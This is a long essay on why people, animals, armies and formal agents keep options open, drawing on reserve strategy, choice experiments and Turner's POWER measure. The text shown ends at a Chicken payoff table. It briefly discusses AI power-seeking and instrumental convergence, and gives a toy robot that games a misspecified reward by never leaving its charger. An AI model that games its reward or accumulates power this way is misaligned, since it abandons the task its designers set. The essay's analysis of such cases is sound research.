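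De Failly kept leaving troops behind to guard places that seemed threatened. By the evening of 5 August his corps was spread over 22 miles, and he replied that he could send only one division the next day. The division set out at 7.30 in the morning, stopped at every crossroads while scouts searched the side roads, and took nine and a half hours to cover 14 miles. When it arrived, MacMahon had already lost the battle of Froeschwiller.

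De Failly had reason to worry, because Prussian patrols had crossed the frontier and he had heard that enemy cavalry had cut the railway. He didn't know, as Foch did, that the corps would meet no enemy on its way. But Foch also explains how de Failly could have dealt with the uncertainty. Cavalry could have searched the roads from which an attack might come, and a brigade with artillery could have blocked the junction where those roads met while the rest of the corps marched past on a safer road. This would have required some troops and effort, but most of the corps could have kept moving.

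Foch blames Fifth Corps for the defeat. His evidence for the delay is much stronger than his evidence that more troops would have won the battle, and he chose his examples to teach officers to obey orders. Still, by trying to protect Sarreguemines, Rohrbach and Bitche, de Failly lost the ability to help where it mattered most.

### France in 1940

Before the German attack of May 1940, the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, assigned his Seventh Army, which an earlier plan had kept in reserve, to advance towards the Netherlands. The main German attack came further south, through the Ardennes, and crossed the river Meuse near Sedan. On 16 May Winston Churchill asked Gamelin where the strategic reserve was and, by Churchill's account, Gamelin answered that there was none.

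That answer was too simple, because France did have other divisions in reserve when the attack began, including three armoured ones. They went into the fighting separately and too late to close the gap. A shortage of reserves may therefore have hurt France less than learning too slowly where to send them and being unable to move them fast enough.

Beaufre traces the defeat to earlier causes, including a rigid plan to hold a continuous front, wait for a blockade to weaken Germany, and attack in the second year of the war at the earliest. Many people at the time blamed poor equipment and the tactical mistake of underestimating tanks and aircraft. Beaufre thought the equipment was less deficient than people claimed, and came to see failures of strategy as well. He also thought France had lacked options before the war began. As Shurkin explains, the French army was built for full national mobilisation,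 so when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, France had to choose between total war and doing nothing. Beaufre wanted a small force that could move quickly and fight a limited war. He had watched the defeat from headquarters, so he knew it closely but also had a personal stake in explaining it.

Clausewitz held that reserves should match the degree of uncertainty, but he expected a country to know the route of an invasion in advance. In 1940 the French high command expected the main attack further north, in central Belgium, and took days to understand its mistake. Clausewitz's rule would have given France a reason to keep the Seventh Army in reserve. The British theorist J. F. C. Fuller, whom Baillergeon and Sutherland quote, argued that as armies become more mobile they can surprise their opponents in more ways, so those opponents need stronger reserves.

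## Do people and animals pay to keep choices available?

Experimenters can test whether people and animals want options that are no use to them by offering a choice that can't increase their reward. If the subjects prefer to have the choice anyway, and give something up for it, they must value it for some reason other than the reward. A general who keeps troops in reserve doesn't provide this evidence, because he keeps them to win a battle.

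In the standard test, the subject first picks between a free option and a forced option. The free option leads to a choice between two or more actions, while the forced option leads to a single action that the subject has to take. The experimenter sets the rewards so that the best action after the free option brings the same reward as the forced action. An agent that cared only about reward would then have no reason to prefer the free option.

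In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability* (2023), Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues gave this test to 58 people, using abstract pictures that paid out with fixed probabilities. Participants first practised both options equally often. The best picture paid out 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on the block of trials. Participants chose the free option on 64% of trials, with little difference between blocks.

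Participants' preference for the free option didn't fade as a block went on, as it should have if they had wanted it out of curiosity or to find out which picture was best. People also tend to like something more after choosing it over a close rival, which could make the free option seem better. But there was no close rival in the 100% block, because one of the two free pictures always paid and the other never did. Choosing freely in that block could only cost participants money, because they sometimes picked the wrong picture. They won 98.9% of the time after the free option and every time after the forced one.

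A second experiment measured how much reward people would give up. The best free picture always paid out 75% of the time, while the forced picture paid out 75%, 85% or 95% of the time. As the forced picture's rate rose, the 36 participants chose the free option on 68%, 49% and then 39% of trials. Munuera and colleagues estimated that the average participant would have no preference between the two options if the forced picture paid out 88% of the time, about 17% more often than the best free one. Participants judged the odds about equally well for both kinds of picture, so they had a fair idea of what they were giving up.

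Even when the forced picture paid out 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 participants still chose freely on some trials. This is weaker evidence, because people in such experiments often try the worse option now and then. Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the researchers' models of individual choices, 28% worried about the worst result a free choice could bring, and their preference for choosing freely weakened as the risk rose.

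### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

Voss and Homzie ran a similar test on rats much earlier, in a 1970 experiment described in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014). The rats preferred a maze path that offered a choice of routes to a direct path, although both led to the same outcome. But a branching path also offers more variety, so the rats might have wanted variety rather than choice.

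Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, found that pigeons preferred two lit keys that led to food over one. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, got the same result with hens. The birds might have preferred seeing more lights, so Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, lit four keys every time. If a pigeon picked the free option, three green keys led to food and one red key didn't. If it picked the forced option, one green key led to food and three red keys didn't. Both options showed the same number of lights in the same two colors, and the pigeons still consistently preferred the free one.

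*The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) tests another explanation, that a pigeon may prefer having a choice because it has a favourite place to peck. Of 11 pigeons, three preferred to have a choice, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred no choice. Two of the three that preferred choice strongly favoured one key position.

A bird's preference for a particular key position could strongly affect its choices in Catania and Sagvolden's experiment. If the odd-coloured key is equally likely to be in any position, a bird's favourite key leads to food three quarters of the time after the free option and one quarter of the time after the forced one. But Catania and Sagvolden also fixed the odd colour in positions where the birds pecked a lot or a little, and the preference for free choice didn't change systematically. That counts against favourite positions as the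 explanation for their birds' preference, though the newer result makes it doubtful that pigeons in general prefer choice.

A bird that prefers free choice because its favourite key is more likely to work is using choice for its ordinary purpose, to get what it wants. Catania and Sagvolden suggested that animals may learn that whatever they want at the moment is more often available when they have a choice. Alternatively, evolution may have favoured animals that prefer free choice.

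However, animals don't welcome every extra option. Perdue and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which pigeons could either choose between a small early reward and a larger later one, or be offered only the later one. They preferred to have the choice when the early reward was reasonable, but avoided it when that reward was hardly worth taking. In a 1999 study by Suzuki, long-tailed macaques opted to have a choice more often when it included more good alternatives.

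Perdue and colleagues tested six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys on four short computer tasks that earned food pellets. A monkey could move a cursor to one icon to choose the order of the tasks itself, or to another to let the computer choose. It had to do all four tasks either way, and it earned about the same number of pellets.

When the computer's order was random, the monkeys at first showed no clear preference. After hundreds of trials with each of three pairs of icons, all 11 preferred to choose, doing so about 80% of the time on average. But a monkey that chose could do its favourite tasks first, and may have got its pellets sooner.

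The researchers therefore ran another version in which the computer repeated the order the monkey had last chosen. With the third pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys still preferred to choose, but they did so only 55% to 64% of the time. None of the five capuchins tested preferred to choose. Most of the original preference seems to have come from getting the tasks in a better order.

Perdue and colleagues report that no monkey preferred the repeated order to choosing, but their statistical test could detect only a preference for choosing. A capuchin called Logan took the repeated order in about 77% of 480 trials with the first pair of icons. Logan had no such preference with the next two pairs, so may just have liked the look of one icon. The same could be true of some monkeys that seemed to prefer choosing.

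*Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes another experiment, in which Perdue and Brown offered capuchins two icons that differed in risk but yielded the same amount of food on average. The icon a monkey didn't choose shrank and eventually vanished unless the monkey chose it again. The capuchins periodically picked the icon they liked less, which restored it to full size and kept it available. In doing so they briefly gave up their preferred level of risk, but no food on average.

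How often an animal uses an option is a poor guide to the option's value. Englund and Cronin describe polar bears that played more and showed less repetitive behaviour when they had access to private dens, although they spent only slightly more time in them. Mink spent far more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths, but worked much harder to reach the baths.

### Paying to avoid delegation

People can also keep a choice by refusing to delegate it to someone better at making it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, asked people to choose between pairs of shapes. In some rounds picking the right shape won £10, and in others picking the wrong shape lost £10. No rule distinguished the right shapes, so participants were right half the time. They could then delegate each choice to a computer program after seeing its success rate and fee.

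To earn the most money from these offers, a participant would have had to delegate half the time. The 50 participants in the analysis did so only about 29% of the time. They kept the choice on almost half of the trials where the program was the better bet, but delegated on only about 5% of those where they were the better bet themselves.

In the winning rounds, a participant could expect £5 by choosing alone, but the average participant was indifferent between choosing and delegating only when delegating was worth £8.15. For example, a free program that was right 80% of the time was worth £8, but someone offered it would still have been slightly more likely to choose alone. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the £3.15 difference between £5 and £8.15 the control premium. In the losing rounds, the premium was £4.18.

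Overconfidence explains part of this, because participants thought they were right about 57% of the time. Allowing for each person's own estimate reduced the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. In an earlier study by Owens and colleagues, people could bet that either they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. Given their stated beliefs, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. They gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to do this.

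Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that participants accurately estimated how often they had made the right decision about delegating, and conclude that the participants knew they were paying for control. But participants could know they had made many mistakes without knowing that most of them came from keeping control. The researchers also acknowledge that delegating may have felt more uncertain than choosing, even though the screen showed the program's success rate.

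The money at stake was smaller than the premiums suggest. Participants received the average result of ten randomly chosen trials, so keeping control too often cost a typical person about 70p over the whole experiment. We can't infer from this how much salary someone would give up to make their own decisions at work.

### Doors that close

The experiments on delegation test whether people will give up a choice they already have. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested what people do when an option will disappear unless they keep using it. Participants played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Every click inside a room paid a random amount of money, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. In one version the doors stayed open. In the other, each door shrank while the player was elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 clicks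 unless the player clicked on it first.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and a click paid 3¢ on average in every room. The best plan was to stay in one room. Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors stayed open, which cost them 8% of their possible earnings. They switched 16.70 times when doors could vanish, which cost them 14%, or less than 20 cents more.

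Shin and Ariely don't take this result as evidence of irrationality. The players didn't know the rooms were equally good, and had to visit them to find out. If a door may vanish before a player has learned enough about its room, going back can make sense for the reasons economists give for option value.

A second experiment, with 105 people, tested this explanation. Some players practised first, and others learned in advance that all three rooms had the same average. Both groups switched less than players with no information, but the threat of vanishing doors raised switching by about as much in all three groups. Players facing the threat were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back. This used three clicks to learn about a single payment, so it is hard to explain as a search for information. In a third experiment, a visible charge of 3¢ for each switch didn't remove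 the effect.

The players might have valued flexibility, or they might have disliked seeing something disappear. The fourth experiment, with 91 people, was designed to separate these motives. The rooms now paid slightly different amounts on average, and in some versions players could bring back a vanished door by clicking a box, for free or for a fee.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
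|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.06 |
| They vanished for good | 12.76 |
| They vanished, but could return free | 10.38 |
| They vanished, but could return for 6¢ | 13.00 |
| They vanished, but could return for 30¢ | 12.12 |

Players switched significantly more when doors could vanish and return than when all the doors stayed open. Bringing a door back took no extra clicks, so players could reach the same rooms with the same number of clicks in both versions. Someone who only wanted to keep future rooms within reach would have behaved the same way in both. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players were averse to loss and disliked losing a door even when the loss didn't limit what they could do later.

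This is good evidence that a wish for flexibility can't explain the whole effect, but it doesn't show that the wish played no part. On average, players made 6.7 more switches when doors vanished permanently and 4.3 more when they could bring doors back for free. The difference could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one. Some players may also not have realised how little a vanished door mattered when they could bring it back.

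Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms were equally good and the doors could vanish, players kept four to six doors open until the end. When the rooms' average rewards were 1, 3 or 5 points, players kept only one to three open. People can therefore let options go when they can see that others are better. In Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment, the rooms differed by only half a cent per click on average, which was much harder to notice. Ejova and colleagues had only eight people in each group, so their estimate of the difference in doors kept open is rough.

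Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argued that keeping options available may be sensible, depending on how a player expects the options to change. A berry picker needs other bushes because each one runs out, while a violin student improves with practice and loses time by keeping up three other instruments. The researchers had 63 students play a similar game in three imaginary casinos. They told the students that the slot machines in one casino paid less the longer they stayed, that those in another paid more, and that those in the third didn't change, although the machines actually stayed the same in all three.

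In the casino with unchanging machines, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9, which replicates Shin and Ariely's main result. The effect was larger when students expected the machines to get worse, and smaller, but still present, when they expected them to improve. So students adjusted how many options they kept according to how they expected the machines to change.

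Players may bring similar expectations to the original game, which would make some of their switching more reasonable than it looks. But these expectations don't explain the result when vanished doors can be brought back for free, because a player who expects to need another room later can then get to it just as easily if its door has vanished as if it has stayed open.

### Wanting choices and being happy with them

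People can want more options and still be worse off with them. In an experiment published in 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a table in a shop where customers could taste either 6 or 24 kinds of jam. More people stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought jam, compared with about 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose from fewer chocolates were more satisfied and had fewer regrets. Psychologists call this effect choice overload.

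Later studies often failed to find choice overload. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman combined 99 results and found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the decision was difficult or people didn't know what they wanted. So having many options doesn't usually harm people, but it can under fairly common conditions.

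This is consistent with the two-stage tests. Munuera and colleagues compared two pictures with one, while Iyengar and Lepper compared 24 jams with 6. A person may like having a second option but not want to compare 24. Englund and Cronin note that nobody knows whether other animals suffer from choice overload.

Being able to change one's mind can also reduce satisfaction. In a 2002 study, Gilbert and Ebert had photography students make two prints and give one away. Some students could swap their prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice immediately. Those who could swap liked their prints less. Yet when the researchers asked other students which arrangement they would prefer, about two thirds chose to be able to swap.

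Gilbert and Ebert argue that people find reasons to like what they can't change, but don't foresee that they will. Being able to swap prints could still have helped a student who had chosen the wrong one. But students who wanted to keep the decision open were mostly wrong about how it would make them feel, so their preference is poor evidence that keeping it open was good for them.

### Is this a desire for power?

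In the two-stage tests, the subject gains no influence over anyone else and can't get a better reward. Someone who prefers the free option might want power, but she might equally want to make her own decisions or be following a habit that works well elsewhere. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people learn to value choosing because what they choose for themselves usually suits them better than what others choose for them.

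People also value the belief that they caused a result, whether or not they did. In *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, Stolz, Müller-Pinzler and colleagues (2020) had people play different versions of a game. In one they started an automatic gamble, in another they chose between two colours, and in a third they looked for the brightest square of one colour. The researchers fixed the results in advance so that everyone won half the time in every version.

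The players' actions carried no information about whether they would win, so by that measure they had no empowerment in any version. They still felt most in control, and proudest of winning, when looking for the brightest square. In a further experiment, people who felt more pride were more willing to give up money to play that version instead of choosing between colours. They were paying for a sense of achievement, which doesn't depend on how many futures they could reach.

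Munuera and colleagues found a similar gap between choosing and having an effect. In a third experiment, they weakened the link between participants' actions and what happened next. People who had just taken the forced option became less likely to switch to the free one, but those who had just chosen freely were still very willing to choose freely again. The researchers suggest that people repeat their choices to make up for having less control.

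Fehr and colleagues came closer to testing a desire for power over others in a 2012 experiment described by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. One player could make a decision or delegate it to a second player. The first player kept the decision too often, which frequently left both players worse off. Fehr and colleagues mainly attribute this to people's dislike of being overruled, which is different from wanting to rule others. The participants who paid to avoid delegating to a computer program also can't have been trying to dominate it.

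In 2016, Lammers and colleagues ran nine studies of what people want from a powerful position. People who saw power as freedom from others' influence wanted more of it, but seeing power as influence over others didn't predict how much of it people wanted. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence didn't. This fits the idea that people want power partly to keep their own choices open, though the studies measured what people said they wanted, not what they would give up to get it.

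## When does keeping options open fail a lone agent?

Shin and Ariely's players lost money by visiting rooms they didn't need, but an agent that makes no mistakes can also end up worse off by keeping its options open. Extra options never leave such an agent worse off if gaining them uses no resources, the agent can ignore them, its goals stay the same and choosing is no burden. Each of these conditions can fail even when nobody else can react to the agent's choices.

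### A detour for most goals

Keeping extra options open often takes time. Suppose a traveller looking for a home can walk in a day to either a village or a crossroads. From the village, she can settle there or walk another day to the crossroads. She can't settle at the crossroads, but roads lead from it to two towns where she can, each a day away. She can't turn back, so the village leaves her three possible homes and the crossroads leaves her two. If every place has an independent daily reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and she is very patient, her POWER is 3/4 in the village and 2/3 at the crossroads.

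But if she already knows which home she wants, she should go to the village only if she wants to live there, which is true for a third of possible goals. For the other two thirds, going to the village means one less day in her favourite town. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to disprove the natural guess that optimal agents seek POWER by definition.

The village has more POWER but suits fewer goals because POWER is an average, while "a third of goals" is a count. A traveller who prefers one of the towns loses 3/8 on average by passing through the village, but only once. A traveller who prefers the village but goes to the crossroads loses 1/4 on average every day for the rest of her life. Fewer travellers prefer the village, but their losses are large enough to outweigh the others' in the average, while the count doesn't reflect how much each traveller loses. Turner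 and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

The figure she should use depends on what she knows. If she won't find out which place suits her until after the first day, she should go to the village, because she can then expect 3/4 a day instead of 2/3. So POWER is a good guide for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, but it can mislead an observer who wants to predict what an agent with a settled goal will do.

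The detour arises because both routes lead to the same towns. For a very patient agent, the average and the count usually favour the same side when the routes never meet again, as at the fork with four endings. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

### Options that the agent never uses

An agent with one goal and a sure way to reach it only loses by delaying, as the government would have lost by waiting if it had known its dam was good.

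An agent that wants only to keep its options open never uses them. If the traveller cared only about POWER, she would walk to the village and stay there forever, even if she hated it, because leaving would lower her POWER from 3/4 to 2/3. Agents that seek empowerment behave similarly. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) explains that they usually end up in a position where no single step would increase their empowerment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that such agents follow highly predictable paths. The little variety in their behaviour came from approximations in the calculation, so a more accurate calculation would have made them even more predictable.

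Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Most fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. When should its owner drink it? Suppose a bottle is worth n/(n + 1) after n years. If the owner is immortal and perfectly patient, waiting one more year is always better than drinking now. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine and gets nothing, which is the worst possible result. Drinking it after one year would have given her 1/2.

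The same numbers also apply to an agent that gains one new ending each year, since an agent with n endings one step away has POWER n/(n + 1). The puzzle is solved if the owner is impatient or the bottle might break. With a discount factor of 0.9, she should drink the wine after three years, when its discounted value is 0.55. If she is patient but the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each year, she should drink it after nine or ten years.

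Economists met the same difficulty when they asked how much a country should save. In a 1965 model, Koopmans found that a best plan exists if later generations count as much as the present one or less, but not if they count for more, because putting off spending a little longer can then always improve the plan.

Institutions can outlive people, so they can try to postpone things forever. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle, 2021) describes American philanthropic institutions that together control more than a trillion dollars. Their tax benefits grow the longer they leave the money unspent, so the law encourages them to save even when current needs are great. A foundation may have good reason to wait if it is learning which projects work, but the tax benefit grows whether or not it learns anything.

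A designer can produce the same fault by rewarding an agent for having means as well as for reaching ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a way to get something else. Suppose a robot that can clean one room an hour earns 1 for each room it cleans and 2 for each hour its battery is full. It will earn more by never leaving its charger than by cleaning.

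### Goals that call for an ending

Some goals are easiest to reach from positions with very few options. A night watchman who wants only to be at his post loses nothing if the door locks behind him. A runner wants the race to be over as soon as possible. If a program loses 1 point for every hour it runs and can gain nothing, its best action is to shut down immediately. Trying to preserve options can stop an agent from reaching such a goal. This happened under the strongest penalties in the gridworlds where reaching the target ended the run.

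Few random goals favour shutdown. With nine other endings and independent rewards, shutdown is the best ending for one goal in ten. But people don't choose tasks at random, and many useful tasks have a natural end. This bears on one argument that advanced AI systems will be hard to align with human aims, which is that useful goals for which power would have no value are difficult to find. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains this argument and disputes it.

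An agent with the goal "write this report and then stop" has no use for further options once it is certain that the task is finished, but doubt can make them valuable again. Suppose a program earns 10 for a correct report and loses 1 for each hour it runs. If it is certain that the report is correct, it should stop at once. If it is only 80% sure, and one more hour would let it find and fix any mistake, it should run for that hour, which gains 2 on average and loses 1, and then stop. A program that lost nothing by running could gain a little from checking again as long as some doubt remained.

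### Goals about the menu or the past

The larger-set principle assumes that adding an option doesn't lower the value of the others. A doctor running a drug trial may want to be unable to find out which patients are getting the drug. Keeping a list of those patients in her desk drawer gives her an extra option, and this makes the trial worse even if she never looks, because her goal concerns what she could have done.

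Other goals concern the past. Suppose a man has vowed never to gamble. If he gambles once, he has broken the vow for good, even if he ends up exactly where he would have been otherwise. You can't tell from his present position whether he kept it. Unlike the doctor, he may even need the option he refuses, since a man who can't gamble because he is in prison is hardly keeping his vow.

A defender of the principle can describe the outcomes more fully, so that "not looking, with the list locked away" and "not looking, with the list in the drawer" count as different outcomes. When the list is in her drawer, the doctor has gained the option of looking but lost the first of these outcomes, so her case doesn't contradict the principle.

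This defence also stops the principle from ever applying. If every outcome includes the menu it came from, two different menus never share an outcome, so neither can contain the other. Adding the past to every state causes a similar problem for POWER. Suppose each state includes a complete log of the agent's actions, and the agent always has the same number of actions available. Every position then leads to an equally large tree of possible logs. If each log has an independent random reward, all positions have the same POWER.

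Goals about the past are also easy to invent. A robot that only twitches perfectly satisfies a goal that rewards twitching at every step. We should treat such a goal as real only if it helps us predict what the agent will do in new situations, or if the agent gives something up for it. The doctor pays for sealed envelopes in one trial after another, and the man turns down invitations from different friends in different cities. Their goals pass this test, but the twitching goal only describes what we have already seen.

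We also don't need a complete log to represent them. For the man, we can add to each state only whether he has ever gambled. Gambling for the first time is then an irreversible step, like breaking a vase, and the measures from earlier sections still apply.

### Ulysses and the hamburger

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz (1955) opens *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* with this scene, then asks more generally whether a person who makes the best plan today will follow it if everything turns out as she expected.

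Strotz proves that an agent can be sure to carry out her plan only if each extra day of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Suppose she gives a weight of 1 to rewards today, 0.5 to rewards tomorrow and 0.4 to rewards the day after, and she can take either 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 5 and 6 to her, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 only 7.5, so she takes the 10.

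If she foresees this, she has two sensible strategies. One is to remove the Tuesday option in advance, which Strotz calls precommitment. On Monday she would give up to 1 to do it. The other is to choose the best plan among those she will follow. Suppose on Monday somebody also offers her an immediate treat worth 5.5 in place of the later rewards. If she can bind herself, she should refuse it, because she can count on getting 6 later. If she can't, she should accept it, because she would otherwise end up with 5.

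Strotz mentions people who join savings clubs with low returns, and writes that he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and his answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep options open. To include both motives in the example, suppose there is a chance p that Wednesday's reward will fall through. Binding herself is then worth 6(1 − p) and staying free is worth 5, so she should bind herself only if p is below 1/6.

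Strotz notes that a person with the opposite bias, who gives later rewards more weight than present ones, might save for a purchase and keep postponing it, like a miser. He suspects, however, that real misers come to want money for its own sake. Shefrin (2025) describes another inconsistency, in which people decide what risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. For example, a gambler who means to go home after losing 50 may stay once he has lost it.

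When preferences change, it is hard to say whether removing an option makes a person better off. The woman on Monday gets what she wants at the expense of the woman on Tuesday, and Strotz compares one person over time to many different people. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that preferences stay the same and that temptation is itself unpleasant. In their example, a woman deciding in the morning where to eat lunch thinks a vegetarian dish would be better for her, but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime.

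In their model, every dish x has a value u(x), which is how good it would be if it were the only dish available, and a temptation v(x), which is how strongly she will crave it. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

taking both maxima over the dishes on A. At lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest u + v, a compromise between what is good for her and what tempts her. If she picks x, self-control costs her max v(y) − v(x), the difference in temptation between the most tempting dish and the one she eats.

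Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 2, and the hamburger has u = 4. The table shows what happens when the craving is mild (the hamburger has v = 6) and when it is strong (v = 9).

| Menu | What she eats | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | Vegetarian dish | 0 | 10 |
| Both, mild craving | Vegetarian dish | 4 | 6 |
| Both, strong craving | Hamburger | 0 | 4 |
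| Hamburger only | Hamburger | 0 | 4 |

With a mild craving, she eats the meal she would eat in a vegetarian restaurant, but she would give up to 4 to avoid having to resist the hamburger. With a strong craving, she would give up to 6, because she would otherwise eat the hamburger. A diner who feels no temptation judges a menu by its best dish, so both long menus would be worth 10 to her. Kreps's rule that removing items never improves a menu holds for that diner but not for the woman described in the table.

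This model makes the strong assumption that only the most tempting dish matters, which implies that a menu combining two others can't be worse than both. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that temptations might instead add up, or vary at random. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For example, suppose the woman craves hamburgers on half of all days and crisps on the other half, and doesn't know in the morning which it will be. Each has u = 4, with v = 6 on days when she craves it and v = 0 otherwise. Adding either one to the vegetarian dish gives a menu worth 8 on average, because it tempts her only half the time. A menu with all three is worth 6, less than either smaller menu, because something tempts her every day. *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) changes a different part of the model,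 so that resisting becomes harder at the margin as temptation grows.

Whether the ropes reduce Ulysses's power depends on whether we assume that he would act as well as possible without them. The definition of POWER includes this assumption. A sailor with perfect self-control could hear the song and steer past the rocks unbound, so the ropes only take options away by that measure. But Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER that uses what the agent would actually do for each goal instead of the best possible behaviour. By this kind of measure, Ulysses can attain more with the ropes, because he would steer towards the rocks without them.

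### The cost of choosing

Turner and colleagues designed that version for agents that can't work out the best course. They observe that anyone who buys a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone has the power to win. In their example, an agent can go left to a place with two endings, both easy to find, or right to a place with three. On the right, almost every action leads to the same ending, and each of the other two endings needs one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If each ending's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a very patient agent that knew everything would have a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only one ending on the right, with an average reward of 1/2, so it should go left.

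Options can harm an agent if it has to examine them, though options it can't find do no harm in themselves. Suppose each room in a corridor holds a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and looking into a room subtracts 0.01 from the agent's total. If the agent has to look into all of 99 rooms before choosing, it can expect 0.99 from the best one but loses 0.99 by looking, so it gains nothing. If it can decide in advance how many rooms to look into, it should choose nine, for 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. It does better still by looking into one room at a time and taking the first reward worth at least 0.86. With plenty of rooms, it will look into about seven and gain 0.86 on average after the deductions, and adding more rooms can't hurt it because it doesn't have to examine them all.

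An agent may also need to spend effort to keep its options open. Suppose a student has ten hours to practise and will need one of two skills, each equally likely. If a skill is worth the square of the hours she puts into it, dividing her time equally gives her 25 for certain, while practising only one gives her either 100 or nothing, an average of 50. If a skill is worth the square root of the hours, dividing her time gives her 2.24, while practising only one gives her 1.58 on average. Keeping both options open is therefore better when the first hours of practice bring the largest gains, and worse when the later hours do. If she knew which skill she would need, she would do best to put all ten hours into it in either case.

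| The agent's goal or situation | Example | Effect of extra options |
|---|---|---|
| It will learn more about its goal or the world before choosing | The government waiting for a survey | Help, if they cost less than the information is worth |
| It has one known goal and a certain way to reach it | A traveller who has chosen her town | Do nothing; harm if they cause delay |
| It wants only to have options | A traveller who cares only about POWER | Help by its own standard, but it never uses them |
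| It wants to stay put or finish | The watchman, the runner | Do nothing; harm if keeping them means carrying on |
| It wants never to do something | The man who vowed not to gamble | Do nothing if he refuses them; may even be necessary |
| It wants never to have been able to do something | The doctor and the list | Harm, even unused |
| Its preferences will change | The woman on Monday | Harm by its present preferences |
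| Some options tempt it | The diner and the hamburger | Harm, whether it resists or gives in |
| Examining options is costly | The corridor of rooms | Do nothing if it can stop looking; harm if it can't |
| Keeping options takes effort | The student with two skills | Help if early effort brings the largest gains; harm if mastery does |

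## Can an agent with fewer options have more power over others?

The woman who blocks her own Tuesday reward does it to control what she will do later. People also give up options to control what someone else will do, and this can benefit even an agent that feels no temptation and never changes its mind.

If power means having many futures within reach, we can judge how powerful someone is from her own situation. Savings make her powerful whether or not anyone obeys her. The best argument for this view is that people usually want to control others to get something else, and wouldn't need that control if they could get the thing without it.

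Social scientists more often define power by its effects on other people. Max Weber, quoted in Saylor Academy's *Types of Power*, called it the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this as a difference between two probabilities. If a student has a 20% chance of reading a book when left alone and a 90% chance when her teacher threatens to fail her, the teacher's power over her in this matter is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The best argument for this approach is that a person's options may all depend on somebody else's permission, as the traveller's do at the junction where the warden holds the keys.

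### Power as another's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and holds that this equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B cares more about something A controls, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. If the traveller finds an open window or loses interest in the rooms, the warden therefore has less power over her, even though the warden has the same keys and can go to the same places. Emerson concludes that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person, so saying that someone "has power" is empty until we say over whom.

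Emerson gives one example of a home builder who needs a loan. Suppose she depends on a bank more than it depends on her. The imbalance shrinks if she cares less about the house, if she finds another lender, if the bank comes to want her business more, or if all the local builders agree to negotiate together so that the bank can't turn to other customers. Only finding another lender adds to her options. Negotiating together removes one, because she has to promise not to sign a deal on her own.

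### Throwing away the steering wheel

Schelling asked in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) who backs up when two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Game theorists study a similar problem called Chicken. Two drivers, Red and Blue, race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In the table, Red's payoff comes first.

| | Blue swerves | Blue drives on |
|---|---|---|
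| Red swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Red drives on | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

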